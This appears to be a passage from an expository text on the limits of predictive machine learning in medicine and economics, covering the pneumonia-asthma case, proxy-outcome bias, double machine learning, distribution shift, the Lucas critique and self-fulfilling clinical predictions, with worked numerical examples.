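In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, 11% of whom died. They trained eight models, including a logistic regression, a program that learns if-then rules, and a neural network with eight hidden units, on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the rest.

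Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When about 30% of the patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of them had died, for every model. The error rates of all eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that confirming a difference between the regression and any of the others would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients.

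*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) found a much larger gap between neural networks and logistic regression. The study covered 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. A "dire outcome" meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. The best model averaged ten networks, which also learned to predict related quantities such as the length of the hospital stay. Its AUC was 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

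That regression was a weak baseline. It had 102 variables, and the 1,601 training patients probably included fewer than 200 dire outcomes. The same method had reached an AUC of 0.829 with only 800 training patients. A simple model that treats the findings as independent of each other given the outcome had an AUC of 0.854.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the networks were never used on patients. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule-learning program had produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

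The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it. The researchers assumed that the network had learned it too. They knew how to fix this, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody had thought to look for. They therefore chose the regression for use with patients.

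Later work supports their caution. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model to the 14,199 patients. Like the heart transplant model described earlier, it adds up one curve per input, but it also includes ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the network of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-learning program had no rules about them.

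The asthma story is well known but has gaps in its documentation. The 1997 paper doesn't mention the rule, and the 2015 paper gives no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, offers a second explanation, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The two explanations have opposite implications for whether these patients would be safe at home.

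### A correct prediction and fifteen extra deaths

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 have asthma. If they stayed at home, 20% of the asthma patients would die, but doctors send all of them to intensive care, where 5% die. Of the other 900 patients, 10% die. A network trained on many such records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients and 10% for everyone else, and both predictions are correct.

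A hospital that uses the network to send its lowest-risk patients home will start with the asthma patients. Without intensive care, 20 of the 100 die instead of 5.

The recorded risk of any group mixes two risks:

recorded risk = share treated × risk with treatment + share untreated × risk without treatment

The recorded risk for the asthma patients is 1 × 5% + 0 × 20% = 5%, because doctors kept all of them in hospital. The 20% risk for patients sent home has a weight of zero, so more patients or a better network would not reveal it. If doctors had sent half of the group home at random, the recorded risk would be 12.5%, and an analyst could estimate both risks from the outcomes in each half.

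With asthma as its only input, the network has an AUC of 0.526 on held-out records. If a doctor corrects the prediction for asthma patients to 20%, their true risk at home, the AUC on the same records falls to 0.474, worse than guessing. An analyst who chose between the two models by their test results would choose the dangerous, uncorrected one.

Removing asthma from the inputs doesn't fix the problem either. Every patient would then get the average risk of 9.5%, less than half the asthma patients' risk at home. With more inputs, a network might still recover most of the association from wheezing and other signs of asthma. Changing the weight by hand works if someone knows the right value, but that value has to come from outside the records, for example from doctors' experience or a place that treats asthma patients at home.

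Suppose instead that early arrival is the whole explanation. Patients with asthma come to hospital sooner, when their pneumonia is still mild, and 5% of them would die wherever they were treated. The records and the network's weights are the same as in the first version, but sending these patients home is now the right decision.

Whether the network needs repair also depends on who uses it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get. For asthma patients, that figure is 5%.

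Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that, because they had data only on hospital patients, their plan assumed that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They ruled out sending patients home at random as unethical and proposed instead to randomise the doctors, so that only some would see the model's predictions.

The 2005 study's estimate that a network could save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments rests on a similar assumption. At the chosen threshold, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, of whom 5 (1.8%) had a dire outcome. But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital, and the paper's other figures imply that 3 of the 5 dire outcomes were among them. If home treatment quadrupled their risk, as in the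 example, those 3 would become 12, and the network's group would have 14 dire outcomes (3.6%), twice the rate among patients the doctors sent home.

Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, a 2025 working paper, recommends this kind of comparison in general, treating a new prediction system as a change of policy to be judged against the decisions people would make without it. Such a trial measures the effect of letting doctors use a model they can overrule, but it doesn't show that the model's weights describe causes.

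### When the recorded outcome is a stand-in

The choice of outcome can mislead even when the records are accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, examined a commercial system that American health providers used to find patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. The system, which was not a neural network, predicted health care costs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

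Suppose two patients are equally ill and each need $10,000 of care. One gets all of it. The other lives far from a clinic and can't take time off work, so gets only $6,000. If the programme admits people with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will turn away the second patient even if the model predicts both costs perfectly. The mistake is to read cost as a measure of illness. The cost data are correct, unlike the data in an earlier section, which left out the deaths of the women farmers.

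Some outcomes are partly decisions made by doctors. In the 2005 pneumonia study, 27 of the 79 dire outcomes in the test set consisted only of an admission to intensive care. The study counted only emergency admissions, which limits the problem. With a looser definition, "death or intensive care", the asthma patients in the invented example would have a recorded risk of 100% instead of 5%. Caruana and colleagues mention a similar repair for the network, recording every asthma patient as a death in the training data, and note that it confuses the care patients received with dying.

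Predicting illness instead of cost would remove the disparity in this system, but it would not show which patients benefit most from extra help. The sickest patients may be too ill for the help to make much difference. Finding those who benefit most requires estimating the programme's effect, which a prediction of risk does not do, whichever outcome is predicted.

### Decisions that need only a prediction

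Many economists and statisticians reply that causes are often beside the point. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. Someone who is thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dances cause rain. Someone who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast. They write the benefit of a decision as a sum:

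change in payoff = direct effect of the decision + (value of a change in the outcome × effect of the decision on the outcome)

An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so its only benefit is direct. That benefit depends on whether it rains, and a forecast is enough to estimate it. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so any value it has must come from its effect on the rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so a patient who dies within the year gets little from it. They predicted death between one and twelve months after surgery from 3,305 variables in insurance claims, using a penalised regression fitted to 65,395 patients. Of the 1% of test patients with the highest predicted risk, 44% died in that period according to the paper's table, though its text gives 56%. They estimate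 that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, between three and four for every futile operation avoided.

Using predicted deaths to choose patients for surgery works only if surgery has little effect on those deaths. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, many of which the operation itself might cause, and checked that high-risk patients did not seem to have more to gain from it. A harder problem is that the model learned only from people who had the operation. The patients who would replace the high-risk ones did not have it, possibly for reasons that insurance claims don't record, such as frailty, so their true risk could be higher than the model predicts.

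The same difficulty arises in Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which studies whether judges should release defendants before trial. The records show crimes only for the defendants whom judges released, so they can't directly show what the others would have done, even though the decision rests on a prediction and so seems well suited to an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate large reductions in crime, but they say such gains depend on being clear about the decision's goal and on an unbiased estimate of what would happen under other decisions.

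A correct prediction is enough to guide a decision when the decision doesn't change the predicted outcome and the records cover the people it concerns. A small investor meets both conditions, because buying a few shares doesn't move the market. A family choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage can also rely on an inflation forecast. A central bank setting interest rates can't, because its decision is meant to change inflation. A network that forecasts inflation well from job vacancies doesn't show whether inflation would fall if the bank reduced vacancies. Admitting a pneumonia patient to hospital also fails the first condition, because admission is meant to prevent the death that the model predicts.

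A broader reply is that prediction is a scientific aim in its own right. Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory mainly by its predictions. Breiman (2001) contrasted a statistical culture that assumes a model of how the data arose with one that treats the process as unknown and judges algorithms by their accuracy. He wanted statisticians to take the second more seriously. In *Predictive economics*, Pereira (2025) applies these ideas to machine learning in economics. Pereira presents prediction as a complement to causal analysis and accepts that accurate forecasts may not be enough to base a policy on.

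Shmueli pointed out in 2010 that the true model is not always the best predictor. Suppose an input has a real effect on the outcome, with a coefficient of 0.1, but the data are so limited that the estimate has a standard error of 0.2. If the input has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the other inputs, including the estimate adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error. Leaving the input out adds only 0.1² = 0.01, so the model that omits this real cause predicts better.

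Regularised networks routinely shrink or flatten effects that can't be estimated precisely from the data. Their predictions can therefore depend on inputs that don't cause the outcome and leave out inputs that do. A flat response to an input isn't evidence that the input has no effect.

### Networks inside a causal estimate

Networks can nevertheless help to estimate effects, if the analyst adds assumptions that the data alone can't supply. Suppose that a treatment is either given or not. Three assumptions are standard:

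- Among patients with the same measured inputs, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would do with or without it. Economists and epidemiologists call this no unmeasured confounding.
- Patients with any given inputs have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. This is called overlap.
- Each patient's recorded outcome is the one that goes with the treatment received, and one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

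The average effect for patients with given inputs is then the difference between two predictions that a network can make, one for treated and one for untreated patients with those inputs.

Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known way to use such predictions. Suppose a drug shortens recovery by two days for everyone. Without it, mild cases recover in 6 days and severe cases in 16. Half the patients are severe cases, and doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treated patients recover in 12 days on average and untreated patients in 8, so simply comparing the two groups makes the drug appear to add four days.

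Double machine learning removes what severity explains, in these steps:

1. Divide the patients at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train one network to predict recovery time from the inputs, and another to predict the chance of getting the drug. Neither network sees the other's target.
3. For each patient in the second half, subtract the predicted recovery time from the actual one, and the predicted chance of treatment from 1 (treated) or 0 (untreated).
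4. Fit a straight line through the origin to the two sets of remainders. Its slope is the estimated effect.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

A perfect network would predict that a severe case takes 14.4 days to recover and has an 80% chance of being treated. A treated severe case recovers in 14 days, so the actual recovery time minus the prediction is −0.4 days. Counting treatment as 1, the actual treatment minus the predicted chance is 0.2. Dividing the first difference by the second gives −2 days, which is the true effect of treatment. The other three kinds of patient give the same result.

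Real networks shrink their predictions towards the average, and the method is designed to tolerate this. Suppose the predicted recovery times are 1 day too close to the average and the predicted chances of treatment are 5 percentage points too close. The table compares the result with that of a cruder method, which subtracts an equally inaccurate estimate of recovery time without the drug and then fits a line to the unadjusted treatment variable.

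| Errors in the predictions | Outcome network only | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 day, 5 points | −1.40 | −1.66 |
| 0.5 days, 2.5 points | −1.70 | −1.91 |

Halving the prediction errors halves the cruder method's mistake, from 0.6 to 0.3 days. It cuts double machine learning's mistake to about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.09 days, because that mistake is roughly proportional to the product of the two networks' errors. Networks that learn slowly can therefore still give a valid confidence interval, if they meet the accuracy condition that Farrell and colleagues' theorem was meant to establish. Dividing the patients matters because a network fits its own training patients too closely, which would distort their remainders.

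If the records don't include severity, both networks can only predict the averages, 10 days and 50%. The method then returns +4 days, the same as the simple comparison. With many patients, the confidence interval around +4 is narrow, and nothing in the calculation indicates an error. The accuracy of the networks affects how well the method uses the measured inputs, but whether the result is causal depends entirely on the first assumption.

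Overlap fails for the asthma patients because all of them went to intensive care. A good network predicts a 100% chance of treatment for each of them, so the remainder is 1 − 1 = 0 and they contribute nothing to the estimate. The method would estimate the effect of intensive care on other patients, and applying that estimate to people with asthma would be a guess.

Predictive accuracy is also a poor guide to which inputs to include. In the 1997 pneumonia data, the inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. Some were measured after treatment began and might reflect it. They probably help to predict death, but holding them fixed would hide part of the effect of hospital care, just as holding kidney disease fixed hid part of the effect of age.

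Other networks estimate a separate effect for each patient. In a design that Shalit, Johansson and Sontag published in 2017, the first hidden layers process every patient's record, and the network then splits into two branches, one predicting the outcome with treatment and the other without. Each patient's record trains only the branch for the treatment that patient received. The estimated effect is the difference between the two branches' predictions. In 2019, Shi, Blei and Veitch added a third output that predicts the treatment, which encourages the hidden layers to keep the inputs that influenced doctors' choices.

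It is hard to check a network's estimate of how a treatment affects an individual patient. A hospital can compare a predicted risk of death with later deaths, but no patient is both treated and untreated, so no record contains an individual effect. Researchers therefore test these networks largely on simulated outcomes or against average effects from randomised trials. A network can predict outcomes well for both treated and untreated patients and still poorly estimate the difference between them, which is often small compared with the outcomes themselves.

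Researchers can know a treatment's effect when they simulate the patients. In 2025, two groups used this to build CausalPFN and Do-PFN, which follow the approach of TabPFN, the network for tables described earlier. Each group generated huge numbers of artificial tables with known treatment effects and trained a single network to estimate the effect from the table alone.

CausalPFN and Do-PFN learn from simulated tables, so their causal assumptions come from the simulator. CausalPFN's tables have no unmeasured confounding, so its estimates depend on the user's data having none either. Do-PFN trains on tables from many different causal structures, and the user doesn't have to say which one applies. When the user's data fit two structures equally well, the estimate depends on how often each appeared in training.

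The asthma patients' records are the same under two explanations, one in which their risk at home is 20% and one in which it is 5%. A network trained to minimize squared error on equal numbers of tables from each explanation would report 12.5%, which is wrong under either one. Networks of this type can also report a range, which here should include both 5% and 20%.

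## What happens when conditions or decisions change

A treatment effect estimate, like every accuracy figure in the earlier sections, describes the conditions under which the records were collected. Later, the patients may be different, a new drug may become available, or a central bank may change its policy. The network's predictions can also change outcomes, because people act on them.

### Three kinds of change

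Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and later cases. Suppose the marker network's risks of death (4.7% with neither marker, 11.9% with one and 73.1% with both) are exactly right at the hospital that trained it, where 80% of patients have neither marker, 15% have one and 5% have both. Then 9.2% of all its patients die.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the risk for given inputs does not. At a second hospital, the three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of patients, and 20.6% of patients die. The network's predicted risk for each group is still correct. A model that cannot fit the true pattern of risk can do worse. When the four combinations of the two markers were equally common, the best logistic regression predicted risks of 1.4% for patients with neither marker, 15.3% for those with one and 69.8% for those with both, and its average predicted risk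 was correct. At a clinic where 90% of patients have neither marker and 10% have one, it predicts an average risk of 2.8%, but 5.5% die.

Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, if a new drug halves the risk of patients with both markers, to 36.6%, the network still predicts 73.1% because its inputs have not changed.

A prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose there is no new drug, but doctors see the 73.1% and give these patients extra care, which also halves their risk. As with the drug, the network predicted 73 deaths among 100 such patients, and 37 occurred. Lowering the prediction is the right response to the drug, but here it could persuade doctors to stop the extra care, and deaths would go back up to 73.

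Economic forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a published forecast that oil will cost $20 more next week. People may buy immediately and push the price above the forecast.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another. People's decisions depend on what they expect the government or the central bank to do, so an equation fitted to past data reflects their response to the old policy.

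For example, suppose that unemployment, in percent, depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades the central bank keeps inflation close to 2%, with small accidental ups and downs, and everybody expects 2%. The records then fit a simpler equation just as well:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

A government that trusts the simpler equation will conclude that raising inflation to 6% would cut unemployment to 3%. If it does so, people will come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment will return to 5% while inflation stays higher.

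A network trained on the old records would learn the simpler equation and predict held-out months from the same period very well. More hidden units wouldn't help, because people expected 2% in every month of the records. Adding a survey of expectations as an input wouldn't help either, since training can't estimate the effect of an input that never varied.

The critique applies mainly to people who want to predict the effects of a new policy. A forecaster can keep using the simpler equation for as long as the current policy lasts, but can't tell from the equation when that policy has ended.

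### Turning points in China's growth

Forecasters also face changes that no policymaker planned. In *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) predicted China's GDP growth each quarter from about 20 indicators, such as industrial output, retail sales and steel production. They used tree-based models, penalised linear regressions and kernel regressions (which rely on similarities between past periods and the present), but no neural networks. Some models first compressed the indicators into a few factors.

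From 2005 to 2015, the average forecast of the machine-learning models without factors had a typical error of 0.57 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for the average forecast of an expert panel. The table shows typical errors for later years and uses a different survey, one of chief economists.

| Forecast | 2014–2019 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of models without factors | 0.22 | 2.16 |
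| Average of models with factors | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| Kernel regressions with factors | 0.20–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Average of the chief economists | 0.17 | 0.51 |

In the calm years, the models and the economists were about equally accurate. During the pandemic, the average model's error was about four times as large as the economists'. China's growth fell from 5.8% at the end of 2019 to −6.9% in the first quarter of 2020. A random forest forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so it can't predict growth lower than the lowest in its training data, which included no quarter of negative growth for China.

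Kernel regressions don't have this limit, and they had the smallest pandemic errors of any of the models. But in the financial crisis of 2008 to 2010 their error was about 1.6 points, against 0.39 for the average of the models without factors. An analyst who chose models by their record in that crisis would have dropped kernel regressions before the pandemic.

The economists knew that cities were in lockdown, but the models had only the economic indicators. Yang and colleagues also looked for the best weighted average of the economists' and the models' forecasts over 2014 to 2023, and the models' weight was close to zero in nearly every version. The survey covers only nine quarters of the pandemic period, so one extreme quarter has a large effect on the results, and the study is strong evidence about only one crisis.

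A neural network can predict values outside the range of its training outcomes, but that doesn't enable it to predict the effects of lockdowns. Even the Hemisphere Neural Network, which gave early warning of the 2021 inflation, made large forecast errors in spring 2020.

### Longer history or more relevant history

After a change, old data can mislead a model, but recent data are scarce. Suppose an analyst forecasts next month's return as the average of past months' returns. Monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points around their true mean, which has dropped from 1% to −1%. The table shows the expected squared error of the estimated mean.

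| Months averaged | No drop | Drop 12 months ago | Drop 2 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

With no drop, the longest history is best. Two months after the drop, every choice is poor, and ignoring the drop is as good as any. A year after it, a 12-month average is much better than a ten-year one.

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to models in general by proving a bound on prediction error. The bound has three parts: how far the best model of a given type falls from the true relation, how much noise a limited sample adds to the estimates, and how much conditions in the training period differ from those at the time of the forecast. A more flexible model reduces the first part but increases the second. Reducing the noise then requires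 a longer history, which is more likely to include outdated conditions. This problem should be severe for neural networks, though the paper tests only random forests and penalised linear regressions.

In forecasts of the returns of 17 American industries from 129 predictors, a linear regression fitted to the latest 64 months did better than a random forest fitted to the entire history in more than half of the industries during each of three recessions. Capponi and colleagues built a procedure that compares candidate models in pairs and chooses the length of the validation window for each pair. Its out-of-sample R² from 1990 to 2016 was 4.9%, against 4.3% for the best method with a fixed window. The advantage was largest in the short recession of 1990 (2.7% against 0.9%) and almost disappeared in the long one of 2007 to 2009 (4.1% against 3.9%).

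A model designed for changing conditions did worst. It assumed that the market switches between two hidden states, each with its own linear regression. Its R² was −2.6% overall and −44% in the 1990 recession, when it had less than three years of data for estimating its parameters.

These R² values are surprisingly high compared with the 0.43% that Campbell and Thompson's ten-year earnings ratio reached for the whole market. The 129 predictors include monthly factors that the paper assigns to every trading day of the month. Unless those values come from the month before, a forecast made early in a month uses information from the end of that month. This would inflate the results of all the methods, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the R² values themselves.

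Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, study the strategy with 12,000 random features from the dispute over complexity. They prove that, for unrelated inputs with equal variance, its average return is proportional to the sum of each input's coefficient in the training period times its coefficient afterwards. With two inputs whose coefficients are 0.3 and 0.4 in both periods, the sum is 0.25. If the coefficients change to 0.4 and −0.3 after training, the sum is zero and the strategy earns nothing on average, even though returns are as predictable as before.

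The strategy earned about 4% a month on American data over the full sample, 7% from 2005 to 2019, and 0.5% from 1975 to 1989. Drifting coefficients could explain these differences, but so could luck or the momentum rule that Nagel found behind the strategy. An algorithm also detected breaks in the estimated coefficients, the clearest in December 1982. The coefficients were estimated over rolling 15-year windows, which weakens this evidence. Neighbouring estimates share nearly all their data, so they move slowly up and down even when the true coefficients are constant, which can easily produce false breaks.

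### Clinical models in new places and later years

*Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection* describes a network that diagnoses several conditions from electrocardiograms. The researchers held out the most recent 10% of the records to test the network on later data. The mean AUC across diagnoses fell from 0.845 on the ordinary test data to 0.715 on these records. Performance held up better for common diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.862 for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

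Another ECG network, in *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, ranked cases almost as well on data from a different source (AUC 0.889) as on its own data (0.908). But its predicted probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average, so a doctor could not have relied on them as they stood.

Networks can also transfer better than simpler models. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, networks tested on an outside database had AUCs of about 0.96 with no lead time, against 0.69 for boosted trees and 0.63 for logistic regression. The study attributes the difference to the networks' use of the order of measurements over time. All the models performed much worse when predicting 72 hours ahead.

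Some models lose accuracy slowly as their training data gets older. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used boosted trees on Hong Kong hospital records. A model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.85 for deaths in 2018, and one trained on patients from 2017 had 0.88. Using data nine years older lowered the AUC by 0.03, which is about the average difference between a network and a logistic regression in Issitt and colleagues' review.

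### Self-fulfilling predictions

All of these measurements compare predictions with what happened, which is misleading when the predictions influence what happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live long enough to make it worthwhile. A model uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months.

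Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, the slow group would do equally well, but only 20% of the fast group would survive, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The model correctly learns the 60% and 40% rates from the records, and the hospital stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%.

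| Hospital's rule | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% survive | 40% survive | 0.60 |
| Treat if predicted survival is above 50% | 60% survive | 20% survive | 0.71 |

The hospital now treats the patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who do. Among 1,000 patients, 100 more die within six months. The AUC rises because the two groups' death rates have moved further apart, so anyone who judges the model by its AUC will conclude that it has improved.

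If the hospital had instead treated nobody at first and then given radiotherapy to patients with a poor forecast, the changes in the table would be reversed, with a hundred more patients surviving and the AUC falling from 0.71 to 0.60.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when a treatment helps every group and a hospital reserves it for patients with a good forecast, the AUC never falls, however accurate the model was to begin with. Whether patients gain or lose depends on the earlier policy: they lose if everyone used to get the treatment and gain if no one did. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no input and an earlier policy that treated everyone or no one, so it describes a simplified hospital. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of a harmful model sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

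Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer in this way, to help them avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook. The paper doesn't show that the score harms anyone, and withholding a treatment that can't help is good care. But, as in the pneumonia case, a forecast of survival can't show whether the treatment would help. *From algorithms to action* warns that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models doesn't protect patients from models that are accurate but harmful.

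Calibration reveals more than the AUC here, because the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after a hospital starts to act on it only if the new decisions make no difference to patients' outcomes. Contrary to a common expectation, a useful model should therefore lose calibration. But calibration fails whether the new decisions help or harm patients, so an analyst also has to check whether survival went up or down.

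### What the remedies can and cannot fix

When the relation between inputs and outcome changes for outside reasons, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent records. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years. Retraining it every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. Without retraining, the model performed worst from 2020 to 2022.

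Retraining has to wait for enough new outcomes, so it helps little just after a turning point. It can also do harm when predictions influence treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a patient with failing lungs who has had a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. Doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only above 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. If ECMO has improved during those years, the records contain no evidence of the improvement for these patients, because none of them received ECMO.

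Retraining does the opposite kind of harm to the marker network's patients, because it lowers the prediction that prompted their extra care.

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to match observed frequencies and usually doesn't change how patients are ranked. It would suit the heart-trace network that still ranked outside patients well. The simplest version adds one constant to every patient's log-odds, which can't correct for a change that affects only one group. After the new drug arrives at the first hospital, 7.4% of all patients die instead of 9.2%. Adding a constant of −0.33 makes the average prediction correct, but the predicted risks become 3.5%, 8.9% and 66%, while the true ones are 4.7%, 11.9% and 36.6%. The network then underestimates the risk of 95% of the patients and still greatly overestimates the risk of the other 5%.

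Monitoring can detect a change if the analyst tracks a measure that the change affects. In the emergency simulation, the unchanged model's AUC was higher than in training, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.4. Changes in opposite directions can also offset each other in an overall figure. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and raised it by 0.07 for younger patients.

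Monitoring a model's performance doesn't identify why it changed. In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported that a sepsis warning system widely used in American hospitals, which was not a neural network, had an AUC of 0.63 at one medical centre, far below the developer's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such a low figure can mean that a model works poorly in a new setting, or that doctors respond to its warnings and prevent the outcome. Withdrawing the model would be right if it works poorly but harmful if doctors are using it to prevent the outcome. They also criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor mostly predictive performance.

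A trial that randomly gives some hospitals or teams access to the model can separate these explanations, because it compares patients' outcomes rather than predictions. It also captures self-fulfilling effects. But such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the treatments may have changed. The result applies to the version tested and may not hold after the model is retrained. An average benefit can also hide harm to a small group, such as patients like those denied ECMO.

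### Would a model of the mechanism transfer better?

A model that predicts survival separately with and without radiotherapy would give 60% either way for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing ones. These figures stay correct when the hospital changes its rule, because the effect of radiation on a tumour doesn't depend on who else gets it. The model would also have prevented the mistake, since it shows that only patients with fast-growing tumours benefit. Its predictions would be wrong if radiotherapy improved, or if the original estimates of its effect were confounded.

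In general, a model of the mechanism still predicts well after conditions change if it describes the mechanism correctly, the parts it treats as constant stay constant, and the change acts through something the model represents. The equation with expected inflation meets all three requirements in the invented economy, but each is hard to meet in a real one.

Lucas's critique encouraged economists to build structural models, in which households and firms plan ahead and respond to policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes an early step. It simulates new policies in existing models of the American economy, assuming that people form their expectations rationally. If the structural equations capture people's real motives, the parameters should stay the same when policy changes.

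Some structural models have failed when economists tested whether their parameters stay constant as conditions change. Oliner, Rudebusch and Sichel reported in 1996 that the parameters of a standard structural equation for business investment were unstable over time. In 2003 Estrella and Fuhrer compared models of the effects of monetary policy and found that some forward-looking ones were less stable than older equations that relied only on past values. The older equations, which were the kind Lucas had criticised, also fitted the data better. When a structural model describes behaviour wrongly, its supposedly constant parameters absorb the error and shift when conditions do.

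Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument that the structural strategy is open to Lucas's own objection. If people are rational, they will have considered that policy might change, and their past behaviour already reflects that possibility. An analyst who models the new policy as a complete surprise will therefore misinterpret the old data.

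A structural model can also describe the right mechanism but get its speed wrong. Suppose the government in the earlier example raises inflation to 6%, and after a year people's expectations have moved only halfway, from 2% to 4%. Unemployment is then 4%. The old equation predicts 3%, and a structural model in which people adjust at once predicts 5%, so each is off by one percentage point. As expectations catch up, unemployment rises towards the 5% that the structural model predicted.
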